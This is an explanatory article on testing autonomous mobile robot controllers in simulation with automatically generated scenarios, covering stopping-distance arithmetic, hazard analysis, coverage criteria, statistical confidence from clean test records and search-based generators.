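# Testing robot navigation with automatically generated scenarios before deployment near people

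## How a robot finds its way among people, and how a generated test works

An autonomous mobile robot is a wheeled machine that drives itself through a building without a track in the floor. Such robots move goods in warehouses, take inventory in shops and carry meals in restaurants, and they share the aisles and corridors with people. Software called the controller uses sensor readings to set the robot's speed and direction many times a second, and its mistakes can injure someone.

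Engineers therefore test a controller before the robot goes to work, and they do much of the testing in a simulator. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who worked with the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics, give the usual reasons in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*: trials with real robots and people are expensive, asking people to behave in one exact way is impractical, and a collision could hurt them. An engineer can write each simulated situation by hand or use a scenario generator, a program that produces situations automatically. With a generator, engineers can test the controller in far more situations than anyone would write by hand.

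Even when a scenario generator is very good at finding failures, its results may not show that a robot is safe.

### Inside the controller

A typical indoor robot senses its surroundings with LiDAR, a scanner that emits laser light and calculates distances from the reflections. Makers process these readings differently, but Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, the introductory documentation of an open-source navigation package for robots, describes a common arrangement. The readings go into a costmap, a flat grid in which each cell has a cost: unknown, free, occupied, or "inflated". The software also needs the robot's position on its map. It gets this from a positioning system, which can match the scanner's readings against the map, and from odometry, which tracks the robot's motion by means such as counting wheel turns.

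Two planners then use the grid. The global planner computes a path, often the shortest one, from the robot's present position to its goal. The local planner follows that path over the next stretch of floor. At each update, it typically projects the robot's motion a little way forward and picks a movement that the robot can carry out. Responding to people is mostly the local planner's job, because a person who walks into the aisle was not on the map when the global planner computed the path. In Nav2, "controller" means only the local planner. In the wider sense, it means the whole chain from sensor reading to movement, which a navigation test examines.

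When both planners fail, the software has recovery behaviours. It can clear the costmap if a sensing fault has filled it with phantom obstacles, back up, spin on the spot, or call a human operator. The robot may do any of these near a person. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, notes that robot failures often emerge from interactions among software components as well as from a fault in one of them, which is a good reason to test the components together.

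In some robots, part of this work is done by a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation and a formula scores the outcome. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety*, trained a simulated robot at the University of York in this way. It earned 1 point for reaching the correct next target, lost 1 point for a collision or a wrong target, and lost 2/5000 of a point for every movement, to discourage unnecessary ones. A collision therefore loses as many points as 2,500 movements. The resulting network contains no explicit instruction to keep, for example, half a metre away from obstacles, so engineers have to run it to learn how close it will drive.

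### The safety stop

Many robots have a separate protective function that can stop them regardless of the controller's commands. A simple example is Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, which reads the sensors directly, bypassing the costmap and the planners. It receives each speed command from the controller before it reaches the wheels, and either passes it on, reduces the speed or stops the robot. Users define zones around the robot. If more than a set number of obstacle points fall inside a stop zone, the robot halts until they clear. A slowdown zone cuts the speed by a percentage, and an approach zone keeps the robot a fixed number of seconds away from any collision. Nav2's developers intend the monitor for obstacles that suddenly enter the robot's view. They also warn that it runs on an ordinary processor and has no safety certification, unlike the safety-rated scanners and motor controllers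 whose technique it copies.

Testers have to decide whether to leave the robot's safety stop on. The stop can prevent a collision and so hide the fact that the controller was driving straight at someone. Turning it off shows how the controller itself behaves, but the test then no longer represents the robot that customers will encounter.

A safety stop cannot prevent every collision, because a moving robot needs distance to stop. As an illustrative example, suppose a cart is driving along a warehouse aisle at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace, when a person steps out from behind a shelf and stands still in its path. The cart takes 0.3 s to react, during which it travels 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 m. It then brakes at 1.0 m/s². The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, here 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.0) = 0.72 m, so the cart needs 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.08 m to stop. If the person appears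 1.2 m ahead, the cart stops 12 cm short of them, but if they appear 1.0 m ahead, it hits them at 0.4 m/s.

A stop zone one metre deep would be too shallow for this cart at full speed. Nav2 supports zones that change with the robot's speed, but a deeper zone helps only once the scanner can detect the person, and the shelf blocks its view until the last moment. To fix this, the controller could slow the cart before the end of the shelf.

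### From a description to a test

The cart and the shelf make up a scenario. The international standards body ISO (2022), in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and everything in them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, with the goals that the vehicle pursues in it. Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail, and the names come from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. Their argument for having three was practical. Experts who discuss hazards need plain language, developers need ranges of measurable quantities, and a test rig needs exact values that it can reproduce; no single notation serves all of them. Their own example of the first level is a car that follows a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway. For the cart, the levels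 might look like this:

| Level | What it holds | The cart and the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A cart drives along an aisle; a person steps out from behind a shelf into its path |
| Logical | Ranges of parameters | Cart speed 0.5 to 1.2 m/s; person appears 0.5 to 3.0 m ahead; person then walks on at 0 to 1.5 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Cart speed 1.2 m/s; person appears 1.0 m ahead; person then stands still |

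Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, use "scenario generation" to mean the step from ranges to specific values. These terms are still in use, but *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) further separates concrete scenarios specified by trajectories from those specified by attributes. The distinction matters for a robot among people. If a simulated person reacts to the cart, fixing the starting values does not fix the person's path, which also depends on what the cart does.

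The ranges should follow from the operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the robot is to work. ISO calls this the "operational design domain", and its conditions can be spatial, temporal or environmental. The cart's domain might be indoor aisles with a level, dry floor, speeds up to 1.2 m/s, and adults on foot. A child on roller skates would be outside that domain, so the cart's makers have made no promise about what it would do if one appeared.

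A scenario becomes a test when someone adds a pass/fail rule, the measurable condition that decides whether the run was safe. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. Chur and colleagues list four elements of a test case: the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. The pass/fail rule belongs to the expected outcome. Their running example is a restaurant robot that shall not crash into people or exceed 0.8 m/s. The speed limit is already a pass/fail rule, but the ban on crashing still needs a minimum distance, and the choice of distance changes the results. If the cart only has to avoid touching anyone, it passes the run in which a person appears at 1.2 m. If it has to keep 30 cm clear, it fails that run and every other run in which a standing person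 appears less than 1.38 m ahead of it while it is moving at full speed.

Edge cases are among the scenarios that testers most want to find. Hodge and colleagues use "edge case" to mean a statistical outlier that the robot will rarely meet and that lies at the boundary of its operating domain. An edge case may be harmless, and a situation can be critical without being rare. A different boundary separates the scenarios that the robot handles from those it does not. For the cart at full speed, this boundary is at 1.08 m, and a person stepping out at that distance need not be unusual in a busy warehouse.

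The triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that exposes a weakness in the controller and leads to a hazard. Without that condition, the system can work as intended despite the weakness. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends, so it detects a slower vehicle late on a curved road. The cart's weakness is that it holds full speed past shelf ends that it cannot see round, and the triggering condition is a person who emerges within 1.08 m. Often the trigger is a combination of features. Hodge and colleagues point out that an obstacle in one place may cause a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular places too, and such combinations are hard to devise by hand.

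### Generate, simulate, measure, generate again

To start a generated test, the generator picks values from the ranges, for example a cart speed of 1.2 m/s and a person who appears 2.5 m ahead and stands still. The simulator then advances time in small steps. At each step it calculates what the LiDAR would measure, sends the readings to the controller, receives a speed command, and moves the cart and the simulated person. When the run ends, the measuring program finds the smallest distance between the cart and the person, which is 1.42 m, and applies the pass/fail rule, which the cart passes.

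A generator that ignores the result draws new values for the next test. One that uses it treats the smallest distance as a fitness function, a number to push towards failure, and tries a slightly harder scenario. When the person appears at 1.5 m, the smallest distance falls to 0.42 m. At 1.0 m the robot and the person make contact, which is a failure. The smallest distance is zero in every collision, but collisions can still be ranked by impact speed, which is 0.4 m/s when the person appears at 1.0 m and about 0.75 m/s at 0.8 m. The PAL Robotics work uses a richer form of this loop. Wu and colleagues record the positions of the robot and the people at every time step, together with values such as the smallest distance, and return them to the model that writes the next scenario.

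Results near the boundary are less predictable than this arithmetic suggests. Chur and colleagues stress that sensor noise and variation in the motors make robots non-deterministic, so the same scenario can end differently on a second run. If the person appears at 1.10 m, the cart has a margin of only 2 cm, which a delay of 0.02 seconds eliminates. A tester who runs the scenario once may record a pass or a failure by chance.

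An unconstrained search also tends to produce scenarios that no controller could handle. If a person appears 10 cm in front of a cart at full speed, the cart hits them whatever the software does. The search loop cannot determine whether this failure counts against the controller, because that depends on whether such an event can happen inside the operating domain and whether the cart should have been going so fast there.

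Birkemeyer and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on cars, sort generators into five groups: those that reconstruct recorded traffic, those that optimise a fitness function, those that combine building blocks systematically, those that rely on experts, and those that draw at random. For robots near people, three families matter most:

- Random placement draws positions and movements by chance within the ranges.
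- Evolutionary search keeps the scenarios that brought the robot closest to failure and varies them to make new ones.
- A language model reads a description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements, and writes scenarios that it predicts will be difficult.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

When the cart hits the person at 1.0 m, its scanner, brakes and software have all worked as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger, a lack of "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) names two sources of it, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The cart has both, because nobody specified that it should slow down at shelf ends and its scanner cannot see through shelves.

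ISO wrote the standard for series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't cover warehouse carts. Researchers who test robots still use its vocabulary, especially its division of scenarios into four areas, based on whether a scenario is safe for the system and whether the system's engineers know about it. The 2022 edition uses the term "hazardous" for scenarios that older accounts, such as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), call "unsafe". Hodge and colleagues keep the older term.

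| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person appears at 2.5 m; engineers have run it and the cart stops | Area 2: a person appears at 1.0 m; engineers have run it and the cart hits them |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a situation nobody has considered, which the cart would handle | Area 3: a situation nobody has considered, in which the cart would hit someone |

Before the loop ran, the collision at 1.0 m was in area 3 (unknown unsafe). It moves to area 2 (known unsafe) once a test has exposed it and an engineer has read the result. This move is the main benefit of a generator. The cart is still as dangerous as before, but someone can now address the problem.

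Suppose the engineers make the cart slow to 0.6 m/s before each shelf end. Its stopping distance there falls to 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36 m, a third of what it was, and in a new run with the person at 1.0 m, the cart stops safely. The scenario now belongs to area 1. But because the controller has changed, the scenarios that the old one passed need to be run again. A cart that brakes at every shelf end may now surprise the person walking behind it.

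Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) warn against treating the shrinking of area 3 as a measure of safety in their account of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but risk also depends on how probable each scenario is and how severe the harm would be. A generator might find forty different collisions at shelf ends, and the engineers might fix them all. How much safer this makes the warehouse depends on how often people there step out within a metre of a moving cart, which someone has to count on site.

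## Theory: why hand-written tests miss conditions, and what passing many tests can prove

The collision at the shelf end depended on two values, the cart's speed and the distance at which the person appeared. A fuller description of each encounter might use ten parameters: the cart's speed, its distance from the shelf, the error in its estimated position, the width of the aisle, the position of a stray pallet, the distance at which the person appears, the person's walking speed and direction, the number of other people, and where the nearest of them stands. If each parameter has five possible values, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 scenarios, and fifty hand-written tests cover about 0.0005% of them.

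Simulating all of the cart's combinations would take too long. In *SASSI*, a York study of a factory robot arm that works beside a person, Lesage and Alexander (2021) needed about five hours on a laptop for every 1,000 simulated runs. At that speed, the cart's combinations would take about five and a half years, and each change to the controller would mean running them all again.

The tiny percentage overstates the difficulty, though, wherever a failure depends on only some of the values. Suppose the cart hits someone whenever a pallet stands on the left, the cart is driving close to the shelf on the right, and the person steps out at a brisk walk, whatever the other seven values are. A test that picks every value at random, with equal chances, has a 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125 chance of combining those three. The chance that N such tests all miss is (124/125)^N. Fifty tests therefore find the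 failure about 33% of the time, and 300 find it about 91% of the time. The odds fall quickly as the failure becomes more particular:

| Values that must coincide | Chance per random test | Found by 50 tests | Found by 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 33% | 91% |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 8% | 38% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 2% | 9% |

These odds don't apply to tests written by an engineer. An engineer who already suspects the pallet may find the failure with the first test, but one who never thinks of the combination can write 300 tests without finding it.

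### Why engineers leave conditions out

Chur and colleagues found that anticipating failures is one of the hard parts of designing robot tests, and that testing practice is often ad hoc. Part of the difficulty is that people test what they have already imagined. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, describe a fictional courier robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a pile-up. It has a plan for grass, but this grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children. Nobody had listed snow as a surface the robot must handle. The robot would have passed every test derived from its requirements, because those tests compare it with a specification that omits snow.

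Knowledge of the design can mislead a tester too. A tester who knows that the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather may test all three and never try snow. When testers and developers share a wrong assumption, their tests miss the faults it causes. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives an indoor example. Two people carry a large sheet of glass along a corridor, and a courier robot detects both people but treats the space between them as free. An engineer who thinks of people as separate obstacles might test with one person, two people and a crowd, but never with anything transparent between them.

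Engineers also tend to vary one factor at a time, so when a test fails, they know which change was responsible. For the cart, this takes one baseline test and 4 × 10 = 40 variations, 41 tests in all, and every value of every parameter appears at least once. But no test contains two departures from the baseline, so these tests cannot expose a failure that needs two non-baseline values together. They include 405 of the 1,125 possible pairs of values (45 pairs of parameters, 25 combinations each), or 36%.

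The omissions hardest to eliminate are in the definition of the operating domain. The cart's stated domain specifies the floor, the top speed and the people, but not the load. Suppose a full load reduces the cart's braking from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s². The stopping distance grows from 1.08 m to 0.36 + 0.90 = 1.26 m. If a person appears 1.2 m ahead, the empty cart stops 12 cm short, but the loaded cart hits them at about 0.3 m/s. Hodge and colleagues warn that the operating environment may be underspecified, or even unknown, when engineers design the system.

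A scenario generator also has this kind of blind spot, because it can vary only the quantities on its parameter list. The load is not among the ten, so even a million generated scenarios would all use the simulator's default braking strength. Alexander and colleagues argue that generation still helps with assumptions the analyst shares with the developers. Defining a space of situations and letting a program fill it is a very indirect way of writing tests, so the analyst is less likely to repeat the developers' particular mistakes. This argument is persuasive for combinations, since a program will put the pallet, the shelf and the brisk walker together even if nobody had a reason to test them together. It applies much less to the load, because someone has to think of adding it to the list before the generator can vary it.

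### What hazard analysis adds

Unlike random placement, hand-designed tests can draw on engineers' knowledge of how accidents happen. Hazard analysis applies that knowledge systematically. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods are mostly used to find components that fail, but *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from accidents in which every component worked as designed. In its account of the Mars Polar Lander, the sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew such sensors would. The software requirements did not mention this, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

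*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the method's four steps. First, the analysts name the losses and hazards. For the cart, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is being closer to a person than its stopping distance. Next, they draw the control structure, in which the controller commands the motors and the scanner reports back. They then look for unsafe control actions by asking when it would be dangerous for the controller to give a command, withhold it, mistime it, or hold it for too long. An example is "The controller commands 1.2 m/s while passing a shelf end that hides a person." Last, they write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. In this example, the shelf blocks the scanner's view, and the controller treats the hidden floor as free.

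An analyst could do this much on paper, before anyone had built a simulator, and the analysis identifies the dangerous scenario and its cause. It also suggests a remedy, slowing down at shelf ends. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast imaging and likewise converts the analysis into requirements that engineers can test.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They are proponents of the method, and there is less independent support for it. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA and two older techniques to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA yielded a wider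 variety of software safety requirements, but these novices took longer to apply it.

STPA's output is too general to use directly as tests. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), an analysis of a fully automated vehicle at the car-parts maker Continental produced 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. Each scenario describes in words a great many concrete ones, and someone still has to choose the numbers. The analysts also cannot know that their list is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes writing loss scenarios more formally, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning and systematically disturbs their inputs, still does not guarantee finding every loss scenario and may miss rare edge cases.

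Lesage and Alexander found such gaps in their own STPA of a cell in which a robot arm carries metal parts to a welder while an operator works nearby. They removed the safety cage from the simulated cell, kept a sensor that stops the arm when the operator enters, and ran 6,000 generated configurations. They expected every hazard to come with an unsafe control action identified in the analysis, but in many runs a hazard occurred without one. The arm broke its speed limits, which none of the monitored unsafe actions covered. The operator also collided with the arm while it was standing still. The analysis had missed these collisions because its model treated the arm as something that is controlled and gave the operator no controller, so "the operator moves" could not appear as an unsafe action. Lesage and Alexander concede that some of the hazards may come from their simplified simulator, which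 counted any contact as a collision, however gentle. Even so, the runs exposed an assumption they had not noticed, which is a good argument for using both methods. Engineers can use the analysis to decide what to vary and what to watch for, then use the generated runs to find where the analysis was too narrow.

### All pairs in fifty tests

Combinatorial design is a second way to improve hand-written tests, and it doesn't require a theory of accidents. The tester makes sure that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one test, instead of trying every combination of all ten parameters. Two parameters with five values each have 25 combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and fifty are enough for the cart.

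To see why, we can group the ten parameters into five couples and number each parameter's values from 1 to 5. In the first 25 tests, both members of a couple always have the same number, and a standard table called an orthogonal array sets those numbers so that any two couples go through all 25 combinations. This covers every pair of parameters from different couples. In the other 25 tests, all the first members share one number, all the second members share one number, and these two numbers go through all 25 combinations. This covers the pairs inside each couple.

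The same number of tests that covered 0.0005% of the full combinations covers 100% of the pairs of values, compared with 36% for the one-factor-at-a-time tests. These tests will reveal any failure that needs only two particular values, unless noise hides it.

Careful test design has little advantage over random testing when a failure depends on three values. There are 15,000 possible triples of values (120 sets of three parameters, with 125 combinations each), and one test contains 120 of them. Fifty tests contain at most 6,000 triples, or 40%, however they are chosen, and fifty random tests contain 33% on average. If nobody suspects the failure, careful design can therefore improve the chance of catching it by only a few percentage points. Running more tests helps more, and a program can generate them more easily than a person can write them.

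The design also assumes that the five values are well chosen. If the person can appear at 0.5, 1.125, 1.75, 2.375 or 3.0 m, the empty cart at full speed hits them at 0.5 m and stops 4.5 cm short at 1.125 m. A tester may well dismiss the first result, since hardly any controller could have stopped in time, and accept the rest. The tests miss the collision at 1.0 m because it falls between two grid points.

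### Counting situations

Software testers have long counted which lines of a program their tests execute, but that count cannot reveal a situation the program has no code to handle. Alexander and colleagues at York proposed situation coverage, which instead measures the share of external situations that the tests include. In their example, a self-driving car meets four types of road user (car, bicycle, lorry, pedestrian) at 15 shapes of junction. Requiring each type and each shape to appear at least once gives 19 cases to cover, while requiring each type at each shape gives 60.

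It matters when the tester counts a combination of conditions as tested. Under the simplest rule, the tester counts it before the run if, for example, a lorry and a T-junction are both somewhere on the map. Under a stricter rule, the tester counts it only if the car has to deal with a lorry at the T-junction during the run. For the cart, the simplest rule requires only that there is a person in the warehouse, while the stricter rule requires that the person gets in the cart's way.

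Alexander and colleagues point out that a test set can cover every box and still miss a bug. Suppose the car does not allow for the length of a turning lorry. The failure appears only if the two vehicles arrive from particular directions with particular timing. The criterion includes neither direction nor timing, so a test set could cover all sixty boxes without triggering the failure. Every box relies on a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that the system behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in all the situations that share a box. This assumption is false for the cart if one box covers "person appears 0.5 to 1.5 m ahead", because the cart stops in time in only part of that range.

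Any choice of boxes leaves some conditions out. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, tested a simulated drone in a mine using five two-valued factors: whether the route turns a corner, whether there is an obstacle, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. These give 2^5 = 32 situations, each with its own box. They accept that the range of real situations is limitless and that any such list is a choice of where to start. Because the last factor covers only whether a person is present, tests could fill all 32 boxes without a person ever stepping into the drone's path.

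A coverage percentage means little unless the supplier states what it measures. For the cart, five tests can cover every value of every parameter, and fifty can cover every pair of values. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, and covering every full combination takes 9,765,625. A supplier could truthfully report 100% coverage after meeting any of these four standards. A low score is easier to interpret, because each gap is a specific condition that nobody has tested.

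In early experiments, a higher coverage score was only weakly linked to finding more faults, which disappointed the inventors of the idea. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) sorted maps into 216 boxes according to three distances and planted seven faults in the car's software. One generator ran only maps that would fill an empty box, while the other ran every random map it produced, for the same computing time. The first filled about 80% of the boxes and the second 36%, yet both found all seven faults. The average map revealed 5.05 faults with the coverage-guided generator and 4.50 with the random one. In a further series of runs, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found a fault.

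Hawkins and Alexander attribute this result partly to the faults they planted. They had chosen faults that were easy to trigger because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no fault planted, and the effects of subtler faults would have been hard to notice among those accidents. Proma and Alexander made a similar comparison in a more detailed driving simulator, with faults chosen to be harder to find. Random generation revealed more failures, although they had expected coverage to do better.

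The latest York result, from Proma's *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026), looks very different. Proma returned to the mine drone and planted five faults in its flight software. One generator drew situations at random. The other used expert rules, such as "low light and a narrow tunnel are risky", to give each situation a risk score between 0 and 1, and ran only those above 0.7. Over ten runs per fault, the risk-guided tests detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs and the random tests in 12. This supports using causal knowledge more than it supports coverage, because the better generator deliberately skipped most of the possible situations. The study is small, and Proma reports no runs of the unaltered software in the same risky situations. In the earlier mine study, the drone hit a bar in total darkness with no fault planted, so some of the 48 detections may be due more to the tunnel conditions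 than to the planted fault.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the engineers have fixed everything they found, and the cart now passes every test. The inference from that record to a failure rate is a short piece of probability. Let p be the chance that the cart fails in a randomly drawn encounter. The chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so the usual convention is to rule out every p for which the luck would have a chance below 5%. The boundary is where

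(1 − p)^N = 0.05, or N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/N.

Fifty clean runs support a collision rate below about 6%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, and even that is a weak claim in a busy building. If the cart passes a person at a shelf end 500 times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a collision every two days. Supporting a claim of less than one collision in ten years would take about 5.5 million clean runs. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same factor of three to taxis. New York's licensed cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show that a self-driving taxi is no worse, testers would need about 400 million miles without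 such a crash. Alexander and colleagues, citing earlier work on safety-critical software, conclude that testing alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

The upper bound applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. If one of the N runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N. If the engineers fix the cause, the count of test runs restarts at zero, unless they can argue that the change affected nothing else.

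The runs must also be independent, which 3,000 small variations on one encounter are not. Most importantly, the generator must produce each kind of scenario as often as it occurs in the warehouse. A generator that places the person anywhere between 0.5 and 3.0 m with equal probability puts them inside the unmodified cart's stopping distance in 23% of full-speed runs. In the real aisles the share might be one in a thousand, or one in three next to a busy packing station. The failure rate in such tests therefore depends on the generator's range as much as on the cart. The calculation also assumes that the simulator is realistic, although its people and sensors may not be.

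### When the generator looks for trouble

A generator that searches for failures deliberately departs from the real frequencies. If 400 of its 1,000 runs end in a collision, the 40% mainly reflects how quickly the search reached the dangerous region and how long it stayed there. If the same search ran longer on the same cart, it might produce 80%. The 3/N bound also does not apply when a search finds no failures, because its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the real distribution. Proma and Alexander make a related criticism of the robot-arm study, which Alexander had co-written. They argue that because the study used a measure of how badly things went to guide its search, its results give little basis for claiming in a safety case that the testing was thorough. They expect the same problem with any technique guided by the severity of failures.

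When the real-world distribution of scenarios is known, importance weighting can estimate risk from deliberately skewed tests. Each run's weight is the probability of its scenario in the real world divided by its probability in the generator. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose engineers count encounters in the warehouse and find that a person appears within 1.2 m of the cart in 1 of every 500. They set the generator to produce such close encounters half the time. In 1,000 runs, 500 are close, and 300 of these end in a collision, while none of the 500 distant ones do. The raw failure rate is 30%. But the generator made close encounters 250 times too common, so each has a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.004, and the estimated collision rate in the warehouse is 300 × 0.004 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830 encounters.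 If the engineers had instead drawn 1,000 encounters at their natural frequency, they would have seen about two close ones, and there is a roughly 30% chance that they would have seen no collisions.

The estimate is precise for close encounters but much less so for distant ones, which make up 99.8% of the cart's encounters. Five hundred distant runs without a failure support only a failure rate below 3/500 = 0.6%, which is five times the estimate itself. To lower that bound to 0.01%, the engineers would need 30,000 distant runs without a failure. A generator that produces only scenarios likely to cause trouble can therefore give a very good estimate of the risk in those scenarios and still leave the total risk almost unbounded.

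Calculating the weights also requires knowing how likely the generator was to produce each scenario. This probability is known by design for random placement, but usually not for an evolutionary search, where each new scenario depends on the results of earlier ones. A practical solution is to use the search to locate the dangerous region, then draw a fresh sample from a stated distribution that includes this region often and everything else at least occasionally.

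The real frequencies are harder to estimate. If close encounters make up 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 500, the cart's estimated collision rate rises from 0.12% to 0.6%, and more simulation would not reveal the mistake. Alexander and colleagues expect such estimates always to be somewhat wrong, so they suggest a wide margin. For example, an engineer who wants to ignore events rarer than one in a million might discard only those estimated at less than one in a hundred million. Few warehouses will have data on events that rare, and the frequencies can change once people get used to the cart and start stepping out in front of it.

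## Random placement and evolutionary search: experiments, and six months of use at a robot maker

Random placement is the easiest kind of generator to build, and an early experiment at York shows how much it can find. Arnold and Alexander (2013) borrowed a method that video-game makers use to create landscapes in *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*. Their program filled a map with random noise, turned the noise into coarse blocks and made every block above a threshold solid. Depending on the settings, the map looked like a cave, a neighbourhood or a rocky desert. The program then put a robot at a random free spot and planned a route to a random destination. It kept only some of the route's waypoints, so the robot had to find part of the way itself.

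The simulated robot had four wheels, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a laser scanner that covered the 180° in front of it. Its controller steered round obstacles using a well-known method called smoothed nearness diagrams. Up to five other robots drove through each map as moving obstacles, following their routes without giving way. Arnold and Alexander generated 500 scenarios, each lasting roughly ten minutes of simulated time.

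Watching all the runs would have taken about 83 hours, so a second program logged events such as collisions and near misses and gave each one penalty points. For example, a run gained 10 points when two robots came unsafely close and another point for every second they stayed that close. The average score was 61, while the three worst runs scored 3,064, 1,574 and 988. In all three, the robot under test collided with one of the moving robots, but the causes differed.

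In the worst run, the robot rounded a corner and hit another robot that was outside its scanner's view. It still couldn't detect the other robot after the impact, so it kept pushing, and the program kept counting collisions. In the run that scored 1,574, the two robots started almost nose to nose. The controller wavered between passing on the left and on the right, and it could not back up to make room. In the run that scored 988, the controller slowed down because an obstacle was near, as its designers intended. But this obstacle was driving towards the robot, which needed to speed up to get out of the way.

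Arnold and Alexander found the last collision the most interesting because it exposed a weakness in the steering method itself, but it scored only a third as high as the one in which the robot kept pushing. A severity score is useful for sorting 500 recordings, but it is a poor measure of how much an engineer can learn from each one.

They also checked the sorting. Ten more runs, picked at random from the top 50, all contained accidents or other abnormal behaviour. They inspected a tenth of the 227 runs that scored below ten points and found no overlooked problems. But that sample was only about 23 runs, so at 95% confidence, up to about 25 of the 227 could still have been misjudged.

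The experiment shows that a generator can find real weaknesses in a controller that many researchers use, without using any information about that controller. It doesn't show that engineers would have missed those weaknesses, because Arnold and Alexander did not compare their generator with hand-written tests. Nearly half of the scenarios produced almost nothing of interest, and evolutionary search is meant to reduce the number of such runs.

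### How Surrealist searches

Surrealist is an open-source search tool for testing robots that move around obstacles. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a doctoral thesis, describes how it works. He developed it for drones, where it can also rebuild a logged flight in the simulator. To generate new tests, it goes through these steps:

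1. An engineer writes a seed, a scenario with a few obstacles that the robot can usually handle.
2. The program picks one kind of mutation, such as moving, resizing or rotating an obstacle, and makes two variants of the scenario, one in each direction.
3. The simulator runs both variants, and the program records how close the robot came to the obstacles.
4. If one of the variants brought the robot closer than the best scenario so far, it becomes the new best. If neither did, the program halves the size of the change. After several successes in the same direction, it doubles the size.
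5. When a mutation stops helping or has used up its share of simulations, the program goes on to another. It ends when no mutation helps or the total budget has run out.

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to pass between two boxes that stand 2.0 m apart. It walks down the middle of the gap, leaving 0.7 m on each side. If the gap is too narrow, it walks around the outside and keeps 0.5 m away from the boxes. The mutation slides the left box sideways, at first by 0.8 m.

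| Round | Step | Gap and smallest distance in each variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | 2.0 m gap: 0.70 m | Starting point |
| 1 | 0.8 m | 1.2 m gap: 0.30 m; 2.8 m gap: 1.10 m | Keep the 1.2 m gap |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.4 m gap: 0.50 m, by the outside route; 2.0 m gap: 0.70 m, already known | Keep neither, halve the step |
| 3 | 0.4 m | 0.8 m gap: 0.10 m; 1.6 m gap: 0.50 m | Keep the 0.8 m gap |

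After six simulations, the search has found a gap that leaves the robot 10 cm on each side, so a small error in the robot's estimated position could cause a collision. The search doesn't close the gap completely because, as in round 2, a blocked path sends the robot another way, which increases its distance from the boxes.

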